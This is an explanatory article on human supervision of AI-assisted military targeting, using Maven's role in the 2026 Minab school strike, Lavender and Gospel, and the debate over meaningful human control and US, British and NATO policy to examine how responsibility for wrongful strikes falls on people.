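# Human oversight of AI-assisted targeting and the responsibility of the people who supervise it

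## What does a person supervising AI-assisted targeting do?

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to find, identify and rank things an armed force might attack. The software processes satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence reports, and passes its results to people who decide whether to strike. Software that leaves this decision to a person is called an AI decision-support system. The United States relied on one, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Israel has used two, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza, and Ukraine uses several to combine data from its sensors.

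*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how US officer cadets use AI advice, notes that militaries such as the American one have policies meant to keep humans in charge of the use of force. In practice, this makes somebody a supervisor, who must approve, monitor or stop a strike that an AI system proposes or carries out. This role differs from that of an operator, who works the weapon or its console. Whether supervisors can control what happens, and what they should answer for when a strike kills the wrong people, depends first on what the job involves and how much of it the software has already done by the time a person looks.

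### How Maven works

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when its drones and satellites were recording far more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the project's main product as a single map-based screen that combines sources analysts used to consult on separate terminals, sometimes on paper. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the images for objects of interest, and users can choose a weapon, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

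Since late 2024 the system has also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Users can question it in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and has turned to other suppliers. The office that oversees Maven changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, Newsroom America reported.

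### One target, step by step

The formal targeting process is older than the AI software used in it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to damage assessment, and NATO's cycle is much the same. Suppose the target is a warehouse at the edge of a town, where the enemy may be storing missiles.

A computer-vision model first detects launch vehicles beside the warehouse and draws a yellow box around them on the user's screen. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label, and is the first person who can prevent the strike. If the analyst confirms it, they nominate the warehouse for further work and open an electronic folder on it, recording where it is, what it does for the enemy, and how much its loss would matter. At this stage, Maven helps mainly by putting the sources in one place. Drew Cukor, the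 retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

The work sometimes starts from a list of targets rather than a single detection. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have the system list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The software then sets the order in which people look at the candidates.

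Verification comes next, and people still do most of it. If analysts could easily misread a target, or civilians may also be using it, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies for a second opinion, which is called vetting. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Software can help by comparing independent sources, for instance by checking that a suspect telephone is at the address linked to it. Deciding how far to trust a source is harder to automate, as the international lawyer Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Cross-checking doesn't help if the underlying record is out of date, as it was for the school in Minab. The school had once been part of an Iranian military base, and a US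 missile hit it on the first day of the war.

US commanders get legal review from a staff judge advocate, a military lawyer who advises them and their staff but does not make the decision. This review relies mainly on three rules of the law of war.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. The warehouse's status depends on whether the enemy is using it to store missiles.

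The proportionality rule forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers could reasonably have expected beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach.

Precautions in attack are duties of care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, must choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Sari points out that verification must come before weighing proportionality, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives.

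Trained and certified staff supply the estimate of civilian harm for each suitable weapon. Under the doctrine, nobody may authorise a strike based on that estimate alone. CSIS's non-exhaustive list of Maven's main functions includes no tool for judging whether a strike is lawful. The closest item is a library of policy documents on sharing intelligence with allies, which is run by a language model.

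The joint force commander receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and approves, rejects or changes it. The commander can delegate this decision. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the limit for the theatre, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Maven sends the request along the chain of command and proposes which aircraft or battery should attack, comparing the options by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. None of this help reduces the commander's responsibility. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, even the intelligence agencies' vetting is meant to clarify risk and "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

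At the strike stage, operators must also positively identify the warehouse as the target that the board validated, and they keep checking throughout the engagement in case something changes. If a school bus stops outside, the duty to cancel or suspend may apply, and the person watching the video feed may be the only one who knows the bus is there.

After a strike, analysts confirm that the weapon hit, estimate the damage and recommend whether to attack again. Maven stores these assessments. Klare reports that Maven can also review them and produce a new target list within minutes. When it does, an error in one damage report can carry over into the next round of strikes.

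This procedure is for targets that planners know about in advance. For a target that may soon be gone, such as a mobile launcher, the staff run a compressed version: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The legal duties are the same, but US doctrine accepts that such targets may go to execution with a less detailed file, so supervisors tend to know least about the most urgent targets.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

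The best-known figure for how Maven affects the number of people needed for targeting comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in Iraq. CSIS repeats the comparison, as do Kahn and colleagues, who credit Probasco but also write that Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100. Probasco's passage compares staff numbers at equal performance and gives no figure for time.

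The comparison needs some caution. The corps achieved its result in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise, but she cites no source for either number and does not explain how anyone measured performance. The comparison also omits how many wrong targets each cell approved, which matters most for judging a supervisor's work.

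Supporters of the system think such numbers are good for human judgment, because people can spend their time thinking if software gathers the information. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it offers no measurement of rigour, and a headquarters could also use the time it saves to handle more targets. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Klare cites a White House count of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Probasco reports that Army leaders have hoped to make 1,000 decisions in an hour, each to strike a target or dismiss it. At that rate, each member of a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per target, even if all of them did nothing but decide.

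### In, on and out of the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a decision-support system, at least one human decision comes between the software's output and any use of force. Palantir describes Maven as a decision-support system. According to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the company maintains that Maven takes no lethal decisions by itself and that people select and approve every target. That could be true at almost any speed, since a person can approve a target after studying its folder for an hour or after glancing at the screen. Sari writes that some decision-support systems leave the human decision open, while others may reduce it to confirming what the software has found.

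People usually describe the supervisor's position in relation to a loop, the cycle from detection to attack. A person is in the loop if each attack needs their approval, as with Maven.

A person on the loop can stop an attack, but the attack does not need their approval. The standard example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships against incoming missiles since 1980. Sari describes an engagement that runs from search to kill assessment without operator input. The crew decide when to switch on the automatic mode and can make the gun hold fire, although a fast missile leaves them only seconds to do so. Not all governments class such a gun as autonomous. Britain argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets within parameters that people have set and does not select them by its own reasoning.

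With the Israeli Harpy, the person is out of the loop, meaning that nobody confirms the target after launch. Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signals and attacks when it finds a match. The people who launch it have chosen a type of target and an area but have not seen the particular radar it will destroy, and lawyers disagree about how this affects the duty to verify targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the user must complete verification before launch. Sari replies that this is impossible, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack and cannot be fulfilled until the weapon has found it.

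### Two ways to fail

A supervisor can approve a strike that should not happen or fail to stop one that is already under way. Which failure is more likely depends on whether the supervisor is in the loop or on the loop. If a supervisor in the loop does nothing, no strike takes place, so a wrongful attack normally begins with the supervisor's approval. When the supervisor is on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so a tired or distracted supervisor can fail by missing the moment to stop it. Supervisors in the loop can also fail to stop an attack after approving it. For example, a commander may approve an attack on a warehouse for good reasons at 9:00 and overlook a bus that arrives at 9:10.

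Research on automation has a similar pair of terms. Kahn and colleagues describe errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Both are forms of automation bias, or relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The two pairs do not match completely, because a supervisor can also approve a wrong strike by rejecting correct output from the machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

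They also cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. If that holds for military inquiries, supervisors on the loop will be judged less harshly for failing to act, which is the failure their position makes most likely.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for a wrong strike can mean at least four things. People are causally responsible if something they did or failed to do helped cause the harm. They have role responsibility for the tasks that come with their post. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame, which normally requires that they knew or should have known what was happening and could have acted differently. They are legally responsible if the law subjects them to a penalty or a duty to compensate.

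Suppose the warehouse turns out to contain a clinic, and the strike kills patients. The operator who released the bomb caused the deaths, but was following a valid order, and the sensors showed nothing to raise doubt. A staff officer was responsible for entering clinics on the no-strike list, but was in hospital that week, and nobody had filled in. An analyst had noticed ambulances in the drone video but kept quiet to avoid a delay, so the analyst bears most of the moral blame. If service regulations make the commander liable for every strike the cell launches, regardless of fault, the commander receives the legal penalty despite having asked every question that the folder gave reason to ask.

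## How did people and AI share the work in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces had used Maven to prepare that day's targets. The Express Tribune (2026) recounts a Reuters report of 5 March that US military investigators believed US forces were responsible. The Pentagon has not published the investigators' findings, so most of what the public knows about how the strike was approved comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

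Bloomberg's September 2026 account, which The New Indian Express summarises, relies on people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. CNN, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times have published their own accounts. All four trace the strike at least partly to old intelligence that nobody had corrected, but they differ on how much warning there was for the people who approved the strike.

### An old label

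The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Military Times adds that the school stood less than 100 yards from the Guard's naval installation, and that it had its own website and was active on social media, which means anyone who looked it up could have learned what it was.

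One intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019. The analyst recorded it in a digital tool not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the entry. Accounts differ on how much the analyst understood. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The Decoder's headline also refers to a note identifying it as a school, but its article and The New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg report mention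 only that the analyst flagged changes at the site.

The analyst had seen the evidence and could have prevented the strike by getting the entry corrected. Others may have been in the same position, since The New Indian Express writes that "at least some" analysts identified the changes. It is not public whether any of them could edit the database or told anyone who could. The staff who later reviewed the building had another chance to correct the label, but there is no sign that they saw the note.

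### Warnings, haste and missing staff

CNN reported the most serious claim about the supervisors. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. His sources said they did so out of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab, summarising CNN's earlier report, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform and describes them as repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Neither article identifies that platform as Maven.

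If this is right, the commanders were best placed to prevent the strike, because they had both the warning and the authority to hold a target back. An alert about old data would not have shown that the building was a school, only that nobody had checked it recently. They could have ordered a check or left the site off the first day's list on that basis alone. But the alerts covered targets across Iran, so acting on all of them might have made the opening attack much smaller.

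Commanders had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets because diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, Bloomberg's sources said. The sources also blamed the time pressure on the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), citing the Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Analysts still needed time to check old records against newer images, and The New Arab reports that they could not update everything before the attack began.

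The commander could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this optional step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command, the US headquarters that ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it also requested vetting.

Staff who specialise in civilian harm might have asked different questions than the people who developed the target did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, Military Times reports, citing Politico. According to Bloomberg's sources, no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The one remaining specialist could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a few days.

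Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent. Wes Bryant, who led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center from updating the no-strike lists. He also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there. A full team might still have missed the school, particularly if it had relied on the same database.

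### Approval and impact

Bloomberg reported that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site, which was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, military lawyers and commanders then reviewed it. Any of them could have objected, but Bloomberg's sources said confidence in the label stayed high throughout.

The imagery specialists had the best chance of seeing the mistake. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, and The Decoder repeated this. Images that old would date from around 2019, about three years after the fence appeared and around the time the analyst noticed the changes, so their age does not fully explain why the specialists missed the school. They may have seen the separate entrance but, with the label in front of them, taken the building for another part of the base.

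A lawyer normally has to rely on the facts in the target folder, and a Revolutionary Guard facility would ordinarily count as a military objective. Military Times reports that Claude, the language model inside Maven, automatically drafts a legal justification for each strike. CSIS's list of Maven's functions does not include this one. It is not known whether a lawyer used such a draft for the Minab target, but if one did, the draft would have been no more reliable than the target label it was based on.

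The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers learned at about 9:40 that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. A resident told the Associated Press that one father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

The news agency's analysis of satellite images found that weapons had hit at least five buildings in the compound. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures. Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press could not verify that number.

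The last people who could have stopped the attack were the operators who launched the missiles and anyone watching the site. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company but had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the missiles were almost certainly aimed at coordinates supplied in advance. If so, the operators may have seen no sign of a school. A live video feed could have shown parents arriving and children waiting outside, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had one.

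Counts of the dead vary. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission reported more than 150 dead, including about 120 children, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. The Associated Press treats this as the total, while Cohen treats it as the number of children and counts another 14 adults.

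Some figures from March are higher. Independent experts told the Human Rights Council that at least 175 people had died, according to a United Nations transcript. L'Orient Today's *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026) reports that Tehran put the number of children and teachers killed above 175. Airwars's lower figure is the most reliable because it counts only people its researchers could identify.

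### Was it the software or the people?

No public evidence shows that AI decided to attack the school. In Bloomberg's account, Maven recommended the site and people approved it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a person made the decision. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

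The dispute is over how far the software contributed to the human mistake. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. This would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission, because staff would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. However, the officials were anonymous and were describing what other people expected. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the database did produce warnings and senior commanders set them aside. Both accounts could be true if different people saw different screens, or if junior staff assumed that someone above them had dealt with the alerts.

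According to Military Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that "humans — not AI" were at fault, because people had fed Maven outdated data. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

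Palantir denies fault. It told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. If Maven was never meant to check the data, the staff who expected it to do so had misunderstood their own jobs. The Pentagon has not published the training or instructions that might show why they expected this.

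One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike, Palantir built new tools to recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. This suggests that Maven had lacked such a check or had done it poorly, though a company can improve a product without having been at fault.

Military Times also cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, that put Maven's object-recognition accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on Minab because the published accounts describe a wrong database entry and do not mention a computer-vision model misreading an image.

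The explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. People left the wrong label in the database, Maven carried it into a list of recommended targets, and the reviewers trusted it. It is uncertain whether the strike would have happened without AI. The US military could have made the same mistake without AI by relying on old target data, some of which was already 10 or 20 years old in Syria in the mid-2010s. But by CSIS's figures, the first day's list would have been about a tenth as long without Maven. A shorter list might not have included the school, or might have given analysts time to check it. Maven may therefore have contributed more by making so many strikes possible than by recommending this one.

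### The UN mission's findings

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its report in September 2026. The report also covers Iran's violent suppression of protests and a second strike on 28 February, in the city of Lamerd, which the United States denies carrying out. In the Council's debate, recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said that the report as a whole draws on satellite images, video, expert advice and interviews with 73 witnesses. The team could not enter Iran, and she called for further investigation.

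The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base next door. The mission also found that the building was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use.

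The mission's report, which Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes, concludes that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", meaning that it was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and attacked anyway. An intended point of impact does not mean that anyone wanted to kill schoolchildren. The mission judged that it was worse than negligence to fail to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective.

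According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission also found that the United States had relied, without adequate verification, on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is right, someone had a specific reason to choose this target, and the old label explains less of the strike than US officials' accounts suggest.

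The recklessness finding is hard to assess without knowing what information the people who approved the strike had. CNN's report supports it, because a commander who overrides a warning about old data has at least been told of a risk. The high confidence that Bloomberg's sources described counts against it, because reviewers who were sure they were looking at a military base may not have thought a civilian building was at risk. The mission's conclusion concerns the United States as a whole. To convict an individual supervisor, a court would need proof of that person's own state of mind, to a higher standard than reasonable grounds.

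The US government rejected the report. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither statement, as Gulf News reports them, addressed how US forces had verified the target.

### The unpublished inquiry

According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports that within a week the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which also pointed to US responsibility. By early July, the military had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the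 case needed reviewers independent of the agencies that might have been involved in the strike.

A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command has held it since, and the official said it needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CNN's sources also said Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews. Commanders were still launching strikes on Iran at the time and might have used the interviews to avoid repeating the mistake.

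The delay contrasts with the response to a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for killing ten civilians and gave details of the operation in less than a month.

President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have hit the school. In July, he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be "a conclusive report". Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress called on the Pentagon that month to release its findings. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to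 give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. By early December, it had not released the report, and there was no public sign that it had disciplined anyone over the strike.

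## What does meaningful human control require?

Admiral Cooper said that humans kept final authority over American targeting. That may well be true of the Minab strike, since people could have rejected the target, but they had only days to assess more than 1,000 candidates, and the label they saw was years out of date. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard for distinguishing a real decision from this kind of approval. It requires a person to have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for the attack to count as theirs. Few governments object to the general idea, but governments disagree about how much control is enough and whether a treaty should require it.

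### From campaign phrase to philosophical test

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 thought this promised very little, because someone who switches on a machine and walks away has, in a sense, controlled it too. The group asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. This matters because the duties in the law of war apply to individual attacks. If one decision could cover everything a weapon did for a month, nobody would weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each attack.

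Heather Roff and Richard Moyes defined meaningful human control more fully in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They assumed that most people would reject a machine that applies force with no human control, and that pressing a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not control. They called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for accurate information about the weapon and the place where it will be used. They also called for human judgment while there is still time to act on it, and for someone to be accountable afterwards.

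Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the cadet study by Kahn and colleagues, and Paul Scharre argued in 2015 that such demands can hold new weapons to a higher standard than old ones. Bomber crews in the Second World War often had little idea where their bombs would land, yet few people would say those bombs were outside human control. The comparison is limited, though, because an autonomous weapon can hit something nobody chose while working perfectly, rather than by missing, as a bomb does.

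The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of responsibility, which holds that people can control what they do even when they could not have done otherwise. For example, someone who stays in a room to talk to a friend, unaware that the door is locked, still stays for their own reasons. People have this control when the process behind their action is their own and responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason to act differently could have changed their decision.

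Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to processes that run through machines as well as people, and they set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects because of their role.

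Both conditions can fail even when a supervisor in the loop approves every attack, and a weapon that nobody watches could in principle satisfy both. A person's place in the process therefore tells us little about how much difference they make.

### Testing one approval screen

Suppose the warehouse at the edge of town now appears as an entry on a commander's screen. The entry has a satellite image with a yellow box around a launch vehicle, the label "missile storage", a rank of 14 on the day's list, an estimate of two civilian deaths, and buttons to approve or reject.

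One way to test for tracking is to change a fact that would matter to the commander and see whether the strike changes. Suppose a clinic moved into half of the building last week. The system has responded if a drone films patients arriving and the software raises its estimate of civilian harm. It has also responded if the software misses the patients but an analyst sees them and holds the target back, because the condition covers people and machines together. But if the label and the estimate both come from a database that nobody has edited for three years, the entry is the same with or without the clinic, and the strike will go ahead however carefully the commander reads it. According to published accounts, something similar happened at Minab, where neither the fence nor the school's separate entrance affected the decision to strike.

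Software that sorts targets by military importance takes account of one of the commander's reasons for or against a strike, but may ignore others, such as how certain the identification is. A commander who works down the list from the top will then give the most attention to the most important targets, when those with doubtful identifications may need it more.

Tracing depends on what the commander understands. The condition is met if the commander knows that the software never checks the age of an image and expects to answer for the approval. It is not met if the commander wrongly believes that the software flags old data, unless they had a fair chance to learn otherwise. If they skipped training that explained the limitation, the condition is still met, and their ignorance is a poor excuse. A commander who regards the approval as a formality, because lawyers and analysts have already looked,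 may understand the software well but still misjudge their own moral role.

The test has weaknesses. Tracking comes in degrees, since no targeting staff responds to every relevant fact, and the account sets no minimum. Tracing requires only one suitable person, who could be an engineer at the supplier who has never heard of the warehouse. The system might then pass even though the supervisor controls very little. It is also unclear whose reasons should count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio examined this problem in 2020 using the example of self-driving cars, where the driver's wishes can conflict with those of other road users and lawmakers. In targeting, a system could respond precisely to the reasons of a commander who accepts far too many civilian deaths.

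### American, British and NATO wordings

US policy sets a looser standard. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires weapons to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The update did not change the core of the policy, as Garamone (2023) reported in an official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

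The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a statement in Breaking Defense. It relies on testing, legal review and, for some autonomous weapons, the approval of senior officials. The 2023 version added a working group to lead the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of the American position, explains that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

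American diplomats also argue that the law of war already demands human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it. According to the analysis, a rigid rule could also keep operators "in constant manual mode". This would be a good objection to a rule that a person must steer every weapon, but it is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, which do not require anyone to steer.

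The choice between "judgment" and "control" also matters in practice, because a commander can finish exercising judgment before launch, while control suggests some power over what happens after it.

The Pentagon has been rewriting the directive. On 5 June 2026 (the date given in EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

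The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor on the loop could satisfy that definition without approving any attack, and the corrective action might come only after a strike.

American targeting doctrine is moving the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told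 Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that statement describes current practice, and the disputed chapter is about the future. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could cover both current practice and the systems the chapter predicts.

Britain's main text is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI. It applies to military AI in general, including software that only advises, and puts into practice a 2022 policy under which weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Involvement is a weaker term than control, since even a staff officer who types in a search area is involved. The British position may also be loosening. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain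 may let AI choose targets, but only in a single line, without details.

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, and it kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and each ally applies them through its own rules.

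The three texts apply differently to a supervisor who approves targets on a decision-support screen but cannot find out why the software chose them. NATO's explainability principle counts against this arrangement most directly. Under JSP 936, which also covers advisory software, people should understand the AI they use. The American directive governs weapon systems, and it is doubtful whether a screen like Maven's is one.

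A loitering munition that nobody can call back would be hard to reconcile with NATO's governability principle, at least if it uses AI. Harpy, which compares radar signals with a library, might not count as AI. Britain could allow such a munition if choosing the area and target type was enough human involvement in the circumstances. The United States could allow it once senior officials had approved it. Without that approval, the American directive would block even a weapon that gave its user excellent control, unless the weapon was exempt. NATO's principles don't require comparable approval.

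### Lavender and Gospel

None of these texts sets a minimum time for approving a target or lists the checks a supervisor must make. The dispute about Israel's targeting in Gaza is partly about what can happen without such a minimum.

The Israeli army's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and its Lavender system marks people as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described them in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, in November 2023 and April 2024. Six intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, after which the army let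 officers rely on its lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the sources said the main check was whether the target was a man.

If those accounts are accurate, the officers were in the loop but had hardly any control. Checking that a target is male cannot reveal that he is a police officer or shares a nickname with a fighter. The system would fail the tracking condition for most of the facts that decide whether someone is a lawful target. At an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly, though the number of people attacked is a separate figure.

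The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it would be lawful. It has also said that a human analyst reviews Gospel's recommendations.

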